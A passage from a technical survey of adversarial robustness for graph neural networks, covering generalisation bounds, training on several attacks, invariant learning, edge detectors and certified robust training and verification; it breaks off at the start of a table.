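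$$L_T(f)-L_S(f)\le\rho\,\sigma\,\mathcal V(h,T).$$

The proof compares the worst altered input in $T$ with the worst in $S$. Both lie in $T$ because $T$ contains $S$, so their features differ by at most the maximum in the definition of the variation. Multiplying that maximum by $\sigma$ and $\rho$ bounds the difference in loss, and averaging over inputs gives the result.

In the example, let $S$ allow two new links to ordinary accounts, and let $T$ also allow one injected account with feature $-10$. Under $T$, the mean ranges from 1 down to $-1.2$, a variation of 2.2. The median stays the same, so its variation is zero and the bound guarantees that the median's loss under $T$ is no higher than under $S$.

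The trainer cannot measure the variation under $T$ without knowing $T$. Dai and colleagues therefore require an expansion function $s$, which increases from $s(0)=0$ and satisfies $s(\mathcal V(h,S))\ge\mathcal V(h,T)$ for every model that training could produce. If such a function exists, lowering the variation under the training attack also lowers the upper bound on the variation under the unknown one. For the mean, the variation under $S$ is $2/3$, so $s(x)=3.3x$ is enough. If the injected feature is $-F$ instead of $-10$, the factor becomes $0.3(1+F)$, which is unbounded unless the features are bounded.

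For a GPRGNN, no expansion function exists from edge changes to feature changes. One setting of the model's coefficients ignores the links, so its variation under edge changes is zero. Its variation under feature changes is still positive, and no function with $s(0)=0$ can bound it. Training on edge changes alone can therefore reduce the variation under those changes to zero while leaving the model as vulnerable to feature changes as before.

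On images, Dai and colleagues added a penalty to the training loss for variation under the training attack. They trained a network on small photographs against one kind of pixel noise and tested it on the worst of several attacks, including larger noise, slight warping and recolouring. The penalty raised accuracy under the worst attack from 0.3% to 11.8% but lowered clean accuracy from 88.5% to 85.2%. With another kind of training noise, it raised accuracy under the worst attack from 2.5% to 12.6% but lowered clean accuracy by ten points. Accuracy below 13% is still too low for either network to count as robust. Dai and colleagues say that their bound can be quite loose and that it is unclear whether an expansion function exists for neural networks in general.

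The inequality also holds when $T$ contains altered graphs, by the same proof, if the feature difference is averaged over the labelled nodes. It is not known whether the penalty would help a GNN, because the experiments used only images and whether an expansion function exists depends on the pair of attacks.

### Few labels and a single graph

The bound above concerns a change of attacker. A model can also lose robustness on fresh data when the attacker stays the same. Sun and Lin (2024), in *PAC-Bayesian Adversarially Robust Generalization Bounds for Graph Neural Network*, proved limits on this loss for two kinds of GNN. Liang, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Adversarially Robust Generalization for Message Passing Graph Neural Networks*, state the earlier result for a GCN with $l$ layers as

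$$R\le\hat R_\gamma+\mathcal O\left(\sqrt{\frac{(B+\epsilon)^2\,l^2\,h\log(lh)\,\Phi+\log(ml/\delta)}{\gamma^2\,m}}\right).$$

$R$ is the probability that the model misclassifies the worst altered version of a new graph. $\hat R_\gamma$ is the share of the $m$ training graphs on which the worst-case margin is at most $\gamma$. Each node's features have size at most $B$, and the attacker can change them by at most $\epsilon$. The widest layer has $h$ units, and $\Phi$ grows with the size of the weights. The bound holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. Ignoring the logarithm, quadrupling the number of training graphs halves the second term.

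The number of edge changes doesn't appear because the attacker may choose any links. The proof relies only on the fact that the GCN's normalised adjacency matrix cannot enlarge a signal, whichever links it contains. But $\hat R_\gamma$ also has to allow for arbitrary rewiring, so it will be high for any model that relies on the links.

Liang and colleagues tighten the bound by limiting only the weight changes that affect the output. Because the output has one number per class, the leading factor then depends on the number of classes instead of the width. With 64 units and seven classes, this change alone would shrink the second term about threefold.

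Both results are for graph classification, where the training data consist of many independent graphs. Node classification usually has one graph, whose nodes depend on each other through their links. Treating the whole graph as one example sets $m=1$, which makes the bounds useless, and counting each labelled node as an example violates the independence assumption. The bounds also assume the same attack set in training and testing, so even for graph classification they don't cover unseen attacks.

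The experimental evidence for overfitting comes mostly from images. When Tramèr and Boneh trained on two kinds of attack at once, their networks reached 100% accuracy on the training photographs but only 59% to 66% on test photographs under the worse of the two attacks. They suggest the networks memorised more because they failed to learn features that withstand both attacks.

Extra pseudo-labels often improve a GCN's robustness more than adversarial training does, which suggests that labels are scarce. But this result doesn't show that the model has fitted the training attack in particular. An experiment could test this by fixing the training attack, varying the number of labelled nodes, and checking whether accuracy improves faster under a second attack than under the first.

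### When two kinds of robustness conflict

Training on more attacks does not always help, because a model cannot resist some pairs of attacks at the same time. Tramèr and Boneh proved this for a simple artificial problem. Each input has a label $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$, one strong feature $x_0$ that equals $y$ with some fixed probability, and $d$ weak features drawn from normal distributions with mean $y\eta$ and standard deviation 1, where $\eta$ shrinks as $1/\sqrt d$.

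When $d=10{,}000$ and $\eta=0.02$, the sum of the weak features has an average of 200 for a positive example and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign is right 97.7% of the time. One attacker may shift every feature by up to 0.04, which hardly affects $x_0$ but moves the average of the sum from 200 to $-200$. A second attacker may change the features by 2 in total, which is enough to turn $x_0$ from $+1$ to $-1$ but lowers the sum by only 2. A classifier that relies on $x_0$ is safe from the first attacker, and one that relies on the sum is safe from the second. The theorem is that any classifier's error rate, averaged over the two attacks, is at least one half, which is no better than always giving the same answer.

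A similar argument applies to graphs, which the theorem does not cover. Suppose that half of all accounts are fraudulent and that, before any attack, an account's own feature and the majority of its neighbours both point to the right label. One attacker can change the feature, and another can replace the links. A fraudster who disguises their profile then looks ordinary but has suspicious neighbours, and so does an honest customer whose links an enemy has replaced. Whichever label the classifier gives to this combination is wrong in one of the two cases. The same is true of a suspicious profile with ordinary neighbours, so the average error over the two attacks is again at least one half.

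This argument holds only if attackers can completely overturn one source of information. With smaller budgets there may be no conflict. For example, the simplified GCN withstands four edge changes and also two feature changes. The size of the conflict on real graphs with realistic budgets is unknown, but language models fine-tuned on text and neighbours show something like it. They resist changed links and fail when the text changes.

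### Training on several attacks

Tramèr and Boneh tried two ways of training on several attacks. The "max" strategy runs every attack on each input and trains on the most harmful result, while the "avg" strategy trains on all the results. The table shows percent accuracy on small photographs when the attacker can use the more harmful of two attacks on each image.

| Training | Small changes to all pixels, or larger changes to a few | Small changes to all pixels, or rotation and shifting |
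|---|---|---|
| Small changes only | 16.4 | 8.7 |
| The other attack only | 53.1 | 0.0 |
| Both, "avg" | 59.4 | 65.2 |
| Both, "max" | 61.1 | 65.7 |

Training on both attacks is far better than training on either alone, but on the first pair it still falls short of the 66.2% that one model could reach if resisting one attack did not make it less robust to the other.

An attacker can also mix attacks, for example by combining a half-strength rotation with half-strength noise. This lowered the "max" model's accuracy on the second pair from 65.7% to 56.0%. Mixing does not help against a linear classifier with ordinary pixel noise. It does not help in the averaging account either, where two new links and one changed feature lower the sum by four, the same amount as four new links or two changed features. Real GNNs are not linear, so a model that withstands edge changes and feature changes separately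 may still fail against a mixture.

The method assumes that the trainer can list the attacks in advance, and any attack not on the list remains unseen. Computation also grows with the number of attacks listed. In the training loop of Gosch and colleagues, using three kinds of attack instead of one would raise the work per epoch from about 41 pairs of passes to about 121. The trainer must also choose how to pick the worst attack, because one altered graph affects all nodes at once. Taking the worst result for each node separately trains the model against an attacker who could use a different graph for every node, which is stronger than any real attacker.

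Tramèr and Boneh discovered the gradient masking in their image models by testing them with several gradient-free attacks. The closest test for graphs is an ablation by Tao and colleagues, who removed the special parts of their defence IDEA and kept only training on edge and feature changes. This version lost the most accuracy of the four reduced versions they tried on Cora, though they did not use adaptive attacks.

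### Features that stay informative under attack

IDEA adds a second requirement to training on several attacks. It assumes that a hidden cause, such as a customer's financial situation, determines both a node's label and its features and links. The attacker changes the features and links but not the cause, so a model that could recover the cause would keep working under any attack of this kind.

Nobody observes the cause directly, so Tao and colleagues use a property it should have, which is that once the cause is known, knowing which attack took place doesn't help predict the label. The account's average lacks this property. On a clean graph, an average of 0.33 may usually belong to an honest customer with mixed contacts, but after an attack that adds ordinary neighbours, the same value may usually belong to a fraudster.

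Let $Z$ be the node's representation on the altered graph, $Z_{\mathcal N}$ the representation of its neighbours, $Y$ the label, and $D$ the attack domain, meaning the kind of attack. Training tries to maximise

$$I(Z,Y)-\big[I(Y,D\mid Z)+I(Y,D\mid Z_{\mathcal N})\big].$$

$I(Z,Y)$ measures how much the representation reveals about the label. $I(Y,D\mid Z)$ measures how much the attack domain still reveals about the label once the representation is known. The last term measures the same thing using the neighbours' representations.

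In practice, training uses four networks:

1. An encoder turns the altered graph into representations.
2. A classifier predicts the label from a node's representation.
3. A second classifier makes the same prediction but also receives the attack domain. The loss penalises any advantage it has over the first classifier.
4. A domain learner sorts the attacked nodes into groups and makes the groups as different from each other as possible.

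On Cora, results improved as the penalty weight rose to 100 but fell at 150, when training began to put too little emphasis on the labels. Using ten domains gave the best results.

Tao and colleagues prove that a model trained this way is invariant for all attack domains, including those absent from training, but only under strong assumptions. The label must be a linear function of the hidden cause plus random noise, and a linear function must be able to recover the cause from a representation of the attacked graph. Training must also reach the exact maximum, and the training domains must be varied enough to rule out every wrong solution. In practice, labels are categories and training only approximates the maximum. The most questionable assumption is that the cause remains recoverable, because an attacker with a large enough budget can erase the evidence for it, as when a fraudster copies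 an honest customer's features and contacts.

IDEA's limited variety of domains is another weak point. Ma (2024), in *A Survey of Out-of-distribution Generalization for Graph Machine Learning*, concludes that the success of invariant learning depends greatly on how varied the training environments are. IDEA's domains all come from two training attacks, one on features and one on edges. Its domain learner can split these attacks into finer domains, but it cannot generate injected nodes.

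IDEA still did well against injection attacks. Tao and colleagues also ran a white-box PGD attack on the defended models. On Cora, IDEA's accuracy fell from over 80% under the transferred injection attacks to 53.1% under PGD, but remained well above FLAG's 36.7%. The PGD attack was standard and not designed around IDEA's components, so a determined attacker could probably do more damage.

### Detecting the attacker's edges

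Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph Neural Networks*, take the view that adversarial training on edges partly teaches a model wrong answers, because some changes alter the true label. They use the attack to train a detector instead, and leave the classifier alone. Their method, GOOD-AT, works as follows:

1. Train an ordinary two-layer GCN on the clean graph and freeze its weights.
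2. Attack the clean graph with PGD, and record which edges the attack added.
3. Describe each edge by the GCN's representations of its two end nodes on the altered graph, together with their original features.
4. Train a small network to separate the added edges from the original ones.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 up to 20 times. PGD draws its edges at random, so each detector trains on a different set.
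6. At test time, delete every edge that at least one detector flags, and run the GCN on the rest.

Graph defences have an advantage over image defences because an attacker's edge is a separate object, so deleting it removes the damage completely. But letting any one detector delete an edge puts genuine links at risk. If each of 20 detectors wrongly flagged 1% of genuine links, independently of the others, about 18% would be deleted. The detectors' errors evidently overlap much more than that, because clean accuracy on Cora was slightly higher with 20 detectors (85.3%) than with five (84.5%).

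GOOD-AT assumes that attackers' edges look different from real ones and that PGD produces a representative sample of them. It cannot restore links that an attacker has deleted, and Li, Chen and colleagues did not test it against feature changes. Most of their tests are transductive, so the detectors were trained on the test nodes' genuine links and may have partly memorized them. GOOD-AT still beat the other defences in an inductive test they added.

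They tested two adaptive attacks, both with full access to the detectors. The first samples edges with PGD, discards those the detectors flag, and samples again until it has used its budget. The second adds the detectors' scores to the attack loss as a penalty. The table shows accuracy on Cora in percent.

| Edges changed | Ordinary GCN, PGD | GOOD-AT, PGD | GOOD-AT, redrawing | GOOD-AT, penalty |
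|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 78.3 | 84.3 | 82.6 | 82.9 |
| 9% | 72.2 | 82.7 | 79.4 | 80.5 |
| 15% | 66.4 | 81.6 | 76.5 | 78.6 |

The adaptive attacks lower GOOD-AT's accuracy by up to five points, leaving it about ten points above the undefended GCN. The loss is hard to judge precisely because another experiment in the same paper gives 76.8% for GOOD-AT under ordinary PGD at 15%, nearly five points below the figure in the table. The redrawing attack is also fairly weak, because its gradient steps ignore the detectors. An attack that excluded detectable edges from the start could use its whole search to find the most harmful edges that remain.

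Li, Chen and colleagues offer a more general explanation for the small loss. They conjecture that the more an edge differs from real edges, the more harm it does and the easier it is to detect, so an attacker who avoids detection must do less damage. Consistent with this, the redrawn edges all pass the detectors but hurt the GCN much less than ordinary PGD edges do. The conjecture is unproven, and results on injection attacks suggest that an attacker can hide without losing much strength. When Chen, Yang and colleagues made injected nodes resemble their neighbours, the attack became only slightly weaker against an undefended GCN and far stronger against the best defences.

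Poisoning needs a different defence, because there is no clean graph to train the detectors on. Li, Chen and colleagues found that when Metattack changed 20% of Cora's edges, 98.5% of the changes involved a training node, compared with 19% of the original edges. They therefore train a network on the features alone, use it to label the test nodes it is most confident about, cut the links between training and test nodes, and train the GNN on the part of the graph that contains the test nodes. An attacker who knows this can spread the changes evenly, but that weakens the attack, which then lowers an ordinary GCN's accuracy to 66.8% instead of 60.3%. The defence requires the test nodes to be present during training.

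### Adversarial training with a robust average

The median in the first example limits the influence of any one neighbour, however extreme its features, without any knowledge of the attack. Adversarial training cannot add this limit to a GCN, which averages neighbours in a fixed way, but it can prepare the weights for several mildly misleading neighbours, which the median does not filter out. In theory, the two methods therefore complement each other.

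A robust average works only if genuine neighbours outnumber the attacker's. An account with three neighbours withstands four new links to ordinary accounts, but an account with one neighbour withstands only two. Most nodes in the citation graphs have few links, so this condition is easiest to break where attackers have the most to gain. An attacker can also choose features close to those of the real neighbours, which leaves the filter no basis for giving the new neighbours less weight. *GPromptShield* (2026) points out that attackers can similarly evade defences that rely on fixed properties of real graphs by making only changes that preserve those properties.

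Zheng and colleagues combined adversarial training with RobustGCN, which gives less weight to neighbours with uncertain representations, by training it on graphs with injected nodes. The training helped much more on Cora than on Aminer, and they did not test the combination against an adaptive attack.

Li, Chen and colleagues tested Soft Median on Cora against an attack designed to defeat it, but without adversarial training. It scored 0.42, while an ordinary GCN scored 0.34 under an attack designed against the GCN. The score is the area measure that Mujkanovic and colleagues introduced, on which a model that never lost accuracy would reach 0.61. Soft Median therefore keeps a modest advantage against an informed attacker. Adversarial training might increase this advantage, but measuring the increase would require an attack designed against the combination.

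## Training a graph neural network for provable robustness

Adversarial training fits a model to the worst graph that a search happened to find. Certifiable robust training replaces the search with a calculation that covers every graph in the perturbation set at once. Let $\mathcal L(\theta,\tilde G)$ be the training loss on an altered graph, $G_{\text{alg}}$ the graph that the training attack returns, and $U(\theta)$ the result of the calculation. Then

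$$\mathcal L(\theta,G_{\text{alg}})\;\le\;\max_{\tilde G\in\mathcal B(G)}\mathcal L(\theta,\tilde G)\;\le\;U(\theta).$$

Adversarial training lowers the left-hand side, but the true worst case in the middle can stay high because of the optimisation gap. Certifiable training instead lowers the right-hand side, $U$, which the worst case can never exceed. This bound holds for any algorithm that searches the same set, including ones not yet written. However, $U$ can lie far above the true worst case, so a robust model may get no certificate.

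### Certifying the account by hand

In the worked example, the account and its three neighbours all have feature $+1$, and the classifier takes their average. Suppose the attacker adds links to $k$ existing accounts, whose features $x_1,\dots,x_k$ lie between $-1$ and $1$. Then

$$\frac{4+x_1+\dots+x_k}{4+k}\;\ge\;\frac{4-k}{4+k}.$$

The right-hand side is $1/7\approx0.14$ at three insertions, so up to three are provably harmless, whichever accounts the attacker picks. At four it is zero, which usually isn't enough for a certificate because most require a strictly positive value. The bound is exact, since an attacker can reach it by linking to accounts with feature $-1$.

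Bounds become loose when a model computes several things from the same input. Suppose the model turns the average $s$ into the score

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(s)-\mathrm{ReLU}(s-0.5),$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The score rises with $s$ up to 0.5 and then stays level, and a positive score means fraudulent. With at most three insertions, $s$ lies between $1/7$ and 1. If one bounds the two parts separately, the first is at least 0.14 and the second at most 0.5, so the score is at least $-0.36$, which proves nothing. The true minimum is 0.14. The figure of $-0.36$ would need $s$ to be low in one part and high in the other, which no graph can achieve.

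### Feature flips in a GCN

*Certifiable Robustness and Robust Training for Graph Convolutional Networks* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019) gave the first robustness certificates for GNNs. The edges stay fixed, and each node feature is 0 or 1, indicating, for example, whether a word occurs in a paper. The attacker may flip at most $Q$ features in total and at most $q$ on any one node. A GCN with two message-passing steps uses only nodes within two edges of the target, so certifying each target node is a separate, fairly small problem.

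**The worst-case margin.** Let $z_{t,c}$ be the model's score for class $c$ at target node $t$, and $y$ the predicted class. The quantity to bound is

$$m_t(y,c)=\min_{\tilde X}\ \big[z_{t,y}(\tilde X)-z_{t,c}(\tilde X)\big],$$

where $\tilde X$ ranges over all allowed feature matrices. If this is positive for every other class $c$, no allowed change can alter the label.

**Bounds on the hidden units.** Flipping a neighbour's feature from 0 to 1 adds the matching weight, scaled by the weight of the link, to a hidden unit's input, and flipping it from 1 to 0 subtracts the same amount. Adding the $Q$ largest possible increases, with at most $q$ from any node, to the unit's original input gives the highest input $u$ it can receive. The lowest input $l$ is found in the same way from the largest decreases. The ReLU passes its input through unchanged if $l$ is positive and always outputs zero if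 $u$ is negative, so only units with $l<0<u$ are difficult to handle.

**Relaxing the ReLU.** For an uncertain unit with input $x$, the certificate allows any output $h$ that satisfies

$$h\ge 0,\qquad h\ge x,\qquad h\le\frac{u\,(x-l)}{u-l}.$$

These three straight lines form a triangle that contains the true ReLU curve between $l$ and $u$. In the account example, the input to the second ReLU is $x=s-0.5$, with $l=-5/14$ and $u=1/2$. The upper line gives $h\le\tfrac{7}{12}(s-\tfrac17)$, so the score is at least

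$$s-\tfrac{7}{12}\big(s-\tfrac17\big)=\frac{5s+1}{12}.$$

This is smallest at $s=1/7$, where it equals $1/7$, the true minimum. Bounding the two parts separately failed on this model, but the relaxation certifies all three insertions because it keeps both parts dependent on the same $s$. In larger networks, the relaxed minimum can fall below the true one.

The certificate also lets each feature take any value between 0 and 1, as long as the total change stays within the budgets. The result is a linear program, which minimises a linear quantity under linear constraints. Zügner and Günnemann prove that this program always has an optimal solution in which every feature is 0 or 1, so allowing fractional values does not loosen the certificate. Any remaining looseness comes from the treatment of the ReLU units.

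**The dual problem.** Solving a linear program for every node and every rival class would be slow. But every such minimisation has a companion maximisation, the dual, and any permitted solution of the dual gives a value no higher than the minimum. A reasonable guess therefore yields a valid bound without any solving. For the GCN, the bound has the form

$$\hat m_t(y,c)=m_{\text{lin}}-P-\sum_{(n,d)\in S}\Delta_{nd}.$$

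Here $m_{\text{lin}}$ is the margin, on the clean features, of a linearised copy of the network that replaces each uncertain ReLU with a line of slope $u/(u-l)$. $P$ is a penalty for the uncertain ReLUs. $\Delta_{nd}$ is how much flipping feature $d$ of node $n$ reduces the linearised margin, and $S$ contains the $Q$ flips that reduce it most, with at most $q$ per node. Computing the bound for one node takes about as much computation as running the GCN once per class.

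Guessing the dual variables instead of optimising them lowered the average number of flips that Zügner and Günnemann could certify by only 0.54 on Cora-ML, 0.18 on CiteSeer and 2.3 on PubMed. The flips in $S$ also make a candidate attack, and if they change the real GCN's prediction, the node is provably vulnerable. For every graph and budget tested, ordinary training left at most 30% of the nodes neither certified nor provably vulnerable.

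### From a margin to a training loss

A lower bound on the margins gives an upper bound on the cross-entropy of a node:

$$\max_{\tilde X}\ \ell\big(f_\theta(\tilde X)_t,y\big)\;\le\;\ln\Big(1+\sum_{c\ne y}e^{-\hat m_t(y,c)}\Big).$$

A bound below $\ln 2$ therefore proves that the node keeps its label on every graph in the set, with no optimisation gap to allow for.

Training directly on this bound, the robust cross-entropy, has a drawback. The loss keeps falling as the margins grow, so the model learns to be very confident even on the worst graph, and it may be confidently wrong. Zügner and Günnemann therefore propose a robust hinge loss, which stops rewarding a margin once it reaches a target $M$:

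$$\sum_{c\ne y}\max\big\{0,\ M-\hat m_t(y,c)\big\}.$$

The full objective has three parts. The first is ordinary cross-entropy on the labelled nodes, computed with the exact network, which keeps the predictions accurate. The second is a hinge loss on the same nodes with the target $M=\ln(0.9/0.1)\approx2.2$, which corresponds to 90% confidence in the correct class on the worst graph. The third is a hinge loss on the unlabelled nodes, which uses the model's current prediction as the label and a lower target of $\ln(0.6/0.4)\approx0.41$, or 60% confidence.

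The hinge loss requires only a stable prediction with a modest margin, whereas self-training rewards ever greater confidence in the predicted label. A wrong prediction therefore does less damage with the hinge loss. Training uses only the labelled nodes until it converges, then adds the unlabelled ones.

The next table compares ordinary training with the full objective for a GCN with 32 hidden units and 10% of the nodes labelled. A node is certified if it keeps its prediction under any 12 flips, the budget used in training. All figures are percentages, averaged over five random splits.

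| Graph | Certified, ordinary | Certified, hinge on labelled nodes only | Certified, full objective | Accuracy on unlabelled nodes, ordinary | Accuracy on unlabelled nodes, full objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiteSeer | 17 | 54 | 76 | 67 | 68 |
| Cora-ML | 54 | 74 | 91 | 83 | 83 |
| PubMed | 15 | 62 | 63 | 86 | 86 |

Robust training made the network itself more robust, as well as making robustness easier to prove. On CiteSeer, about two thirds of the nodes were provably vulnerable after ordinary training and 76% were certified after robust training, so more than 40% of all nodes must have gone from provably vulnerable to provably safe. Clean accuracy on the unlabelled nodes did not fall on any graph, although on PubMed accuracy on the labelled nodes fell from 99% to 90%.

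The certified share includes nodes whose predicted label is provably stable but wrong, so it can be higher than certified accuracy. On Cora-ML, overall accuracy across labelled and unlabelled nodes is about 85%, but 91% of nodes are certified, so at least 6% of nodes are certified with the wrong class.

The unlabelled nodes are also the test nodes, so the full objective trains the model on the same certificates that the table counts. The proofs are still valid for this graph, but the model has no such training on nodes added later. Their certification rate may be closer to the one in the middle column, which is 17 points lower on Cora-ML and 22 points lower on CiteSeer.

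Robust training also improved robustness to budgets larger than the one used in training. The average number of flips a node could provably withstand rose from 16 to 36 on Cora-ML and from 6 to 48 on PubMed. At each budget, the model trained with that budget had the largest share of certified nodes. Raising the training budget from 12 to 48 on CiteSeer lowered test accuracy only from 68% to 66%. The attacker could flip at most 1% of each node's features, which is 28 on Cora-ML, 37 on CiteSeer and 5 on PubMed, so with a budget of 12 flips this limit restricted the attacker only on PubMed.

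### Edge changes in models based on PageRank

Edge changes are harder to bound in a GCN because they change how every layer mixes the nodes. Bojchevski and Günnemann avoid this problem by choosing a model that uses the edges in only one step. Like APPNP and GPRGNN, it computes class scores $H$ from the features alone and then mixes them over the graph. The mixing weights come from personalised PageRank, which measures how close each node is to the target.

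Imagine a walker who starts at node $t$. At each step the walker follows a random link with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise jumps back to $t$. Let $\pi_t(u)$ be the share of time spent at node $u$ in the long run. The margin of $t$ is then

$$\sum_u \pi_t(u)\,\big(H_{u,y}-H_{u,c}\big).$$

The attacker can change the weights $\pi_t(u)$ but not the scores, and the margin is linear in the weights. No ReLU comes after the mixing, so this part needs no relaxation.

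The fraud example shows how such a margin behaves. Suppose that the score difference of each account equals its feature and that links have a direction. The three suspicious neighbours link only to the account, and the ordinary accounts link only to each other. Adding links from the account to ordinary accounts gives these margins:

| New links | $\alpha=0.85$ | $\alpha=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
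| 1 | 0.07 | 0.69 |
| 2 | −0.20 | 0.53 |
| 5 | −0.46 | 0.31 |

The second link flips the label when $\alpha=0.85$, but no number of links flips it when $\alpha=0.5$, because the walker then spends at least half the time at the account itself. In Bojchevski and Günnemann's experiments, lowering $\alpha$ also made many more nodes certifiable and reduced accuracy by at most 0.5%.

#### Why local budgets have an exact answer

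Finding the worst graph means choosing links so that the walker collects as much harm as possible, where the harm at node $i$ is $r_i=H_{i,c}-H_{i,y}$. Let $v_i$ be the total harm that a walker collects from node $i$ onwards before jumping back. It satisfies

$$v_i=r_i+\alpha\cdot(\text{average of } v_j \text{ over the links of } i).$$

A new link from $i$ to $j$ helps the attacker if $v_j$ is above the current average, and deleting a link helps if $v_j$ is below it. The algorithm, known as policy iteration, repeats three steps:

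1. Solve the equations for $v$ on the current graph.
2. At every node, choose the changes with the largest gain, up to the node's local budget.
3. Stop if the choices are the same as in the previous round.

This reaches the true worst case because each node's local budget limits only its own outgoing links, so the attacker can make the best choice at every node at once. The worst graph also does not depend on the target node, so one run for each ordered pair of classes certifies the whole graph. That makes 42 runs for the seven classes of Cora-ML. The algorithm needed only a few rounds even with 10,000 changeable edges, and the certificate took a few seconds on graphs with more than 10,000 nodes.

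The certificate is exact only when links have a direction. In an undirected graph, a new link counts against the attack budget at both ends. An attacker who may change each direction separately can also make every undirected change, so the certificate is still valid for undirected attacks, but it may understate robustness.

#### What a global budget costs

Under a global budget, a change at one node leaves fewer for the rest, so the choices at different nodes depend on each other. Bojchevski and Günnemann show that the problem then includes link building, the search for the $k$ new links that most increase a web page's PageRank. Link building is known to be intractable in general, even to approximate closely.

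They settle for a lower bound on the margin. An exact formulation adds a helper node for each changeable edge and needs constraints that multiply variables together. Relaxing these leaves a linear program with one extra constraint for the global budget. Let $p_i$ be the rate at which the walker visits node $i$, and $\bar p_i$ an upper limit on this rate. In the relaxed program, changing a link at node $i$ uses up only

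$$\frac{p_i}{\bar p_i}\le 1$$

of the budget instead of a whole unit. If the walker could visit a node twice as often as it does on the attacked graph, the attacker gets its changes at half price. Tight values of $\bar p_i$ therefore matter, and the authors compute them by running the exact algorithm once for each node.

With a global budget, certification is no longer exact, and it takes longer because the program has to be solved separately for each target node and each rival class. The program's running time grows in proportion to the number of edges. When Bojchevski and Günnemann added a global budget to local ones, they could certify clearly more nodes, because the global budget leaves the attacker fewer options.

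#### Training on the PageRank certificate

Robust training requires the gradient of the worst-case margin. Once the algorithm has found the worst graph, the derivative of the margin with respect to each score $H_{i,y}$ is the PageRank weight $\pi_t(i)$ on that graph. Bojchevski and Günnemann tried two losses, robust cross-entropy and ordinary cross-entropy plus a hinge loss, both on labelled nodes only.

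The attacker could only delete links. The local budget, which limits how many links the attacker can delete at one node, was $d-11+s$ for a node with $d$ links, or zero if that is negative. The trainer sets the attack strength $s$. At $s=10$ the attacker could delete all but one of a node's links, and at $s=6$ only nodes with more than five links could be attacked. Training at $s=10$ raised the share of nodes certified as robust at that strength by around 13%. On CiteSeer, the F1 score, an accuracy measure that balances errors across classes, rose from 0.70 to 0.72 with robust cross-entropy and to 0.73 with the hinge loss. Training at $s=6$ gave the same F1 score but certified fewer nodes overall.

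This is a much smaller gain than for feature flips. One likely reason is that training changes only the scores $H$, while the trainer fixes $\alpha$ in advance. The model therefore cannot learn to rely less on its links, as GPRGNN did to gain most of its robustness under adversarial training. Deletions are also the milder threat, and Bojchevski and Günnemann certified far fewer nodes when the attacker could add links too.

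### How the two forms of training compare

| | Adversarial training | Certifiable robust training |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity minimised | Loss on the graph that the attack found, at or below the worst case | Upper bound on the loss, at or above the worst case |
| Main source of error | Harmful graphs that the search missed | Looseness of the relaxation, except for PageRank models with local budgets |
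| Cost | About 41 pairs of passes per epoch with a 20-step attack | For feature flips, about one GCN run per class for each node; for edges, a few linear systems per pair of classes |
| Models | Any model that accepts fractional edges, including GPRGNN and one graph transformer | GCNs for feature flips, PageRank models for edge changes |
| Largest graph | arXiv, about 170,000 nodes | PubMed, about 20,000 nodes |
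| Clean accuracy | Mostly unchanged, though ChebNetII lost 6.7 points on Cora | Unchanged or slightly higher on unlabelled nodes |

Robustness figures from attacks and from certificates are not directly comparable. Gosch and colleagues attacked each model with one altered graph for all the test nodes, under a single shared budget, whereas a certificate is computed against a separate worst-case graph for each node. The share of nodes that are both certified and correctly classified is therefore a lower bound on accuracy under a shared attack, and may be far below it.

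Minimising the upper bound during training also favours models whose bounds are tight, and these are not always the most robust. A GPRGNN trained with PR-BCD might withstand every graph in its set even though none of these methods can prove it. For feature flips, this preference for tight bounds seems to have done little harm, as clean accuracy held up.

### Proofs for message-passing networks

Later methods prove that ordinary message-passing networks are robust to edge changes, but they mostly check models that have already been trained. Hojny, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying message-passing neural networks via topology-based bounds tightening*, trace such certificates for GCNs back to 2020, when Zügner and Günnemann certified robustness to edge removal. In the same year, Hongwei Jin and colleagues certified robustness to edge changes for the classification of small graphs.

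*Formal Verification of Graph Convolutional Networks with Uncertain Node Features* (Ladner, Eichelbeck and Althoff, 2024) handles uncertain features and uncertain edges together. The method lets each uncertain edge take any weight between 0 and 1 and computes a set that contains every output the GCN could produce. It tracks which quantities depend on the same edge, which the separate bounds in the account example did not do. If the correct label scores highest in every output in the set, the prediction is certified. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, because the set also contains outputs the GCN cannot produce.

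For $h$ uncertain edges and $\kappa$ message-passing steps, the description of the set grows as $h^{3\kappa}$. Doubling the number of uncertain edges can make it 64 times as long with two steps and 512 times as long with three. The number of graphs to check one by one, $2^h$, eventually grows faster, but with two steps it overtakes $h^6$ only at about 30 uncertain edges. Ladner and colleagues can shorten the description, but this loosens the bound.

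Exact verifiers always reach an answer if they have enough time. Hojny and colleagues write the whole network as a mixed-integer program, with a yes-or-no variable for each edge and each ReLU, and solve it with a general-purpose solver. The solver fixes variables one by one and drops a branch as soon as the bounds show it contains no successful attack, so tight bounds save time.

The main idea is to use the attack budget when computing the bounds. Suppose a node sums the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 from its neighbours and the attacker may delete two of the links. Ignoring the budget gives a lower bound of zero, but at least three neighbours must remain, so the sum is at least $1+2+3=6$. On the ENZYMES collection, these tighter bounds cut the average solving time with the open-source solver SCIP from 606 to 231 seconds and raised the number of problems solved within two hours from 5,579 to 5,831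 out of 5,915.

These programs test a weaker property than full robustness, because Hojny and colleagues check only one rival class for each prediction. That is enough for MUTAG, which has two classes, but ENZYMES has six, so the prediction for a graph that passes could still change to one of the other four.

*Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* checks all rival classes and supports networks that combine neighbours by sum, maximum or mean. Its tool, GNNev, starts with the last layer and adds earlier ones only if the proof fails without them. This helps because the number of nodes involved grows quickly with each step away from the target node.

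Lu, Tan and Benedikt (2025), in *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing*, replace the general-purpose solver with RobLight, a tool that runs a quick test and returns "robust", "attack found" or "unknown". If the result is "unknown", RobLight picks one undecided edge and repeats the test on the graph with and without it. The worst-case running time is still exponential in the number of changeable edges, which is unavoidable as far as anyone knows, since the problem is NP-complete. The GNNev paper reports that RobLight is faster than GNNev, but RobLight does not handle feature changes and cannot output a proof for another program to check.

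| Verifier | Networks | Graphs | Edge changes | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
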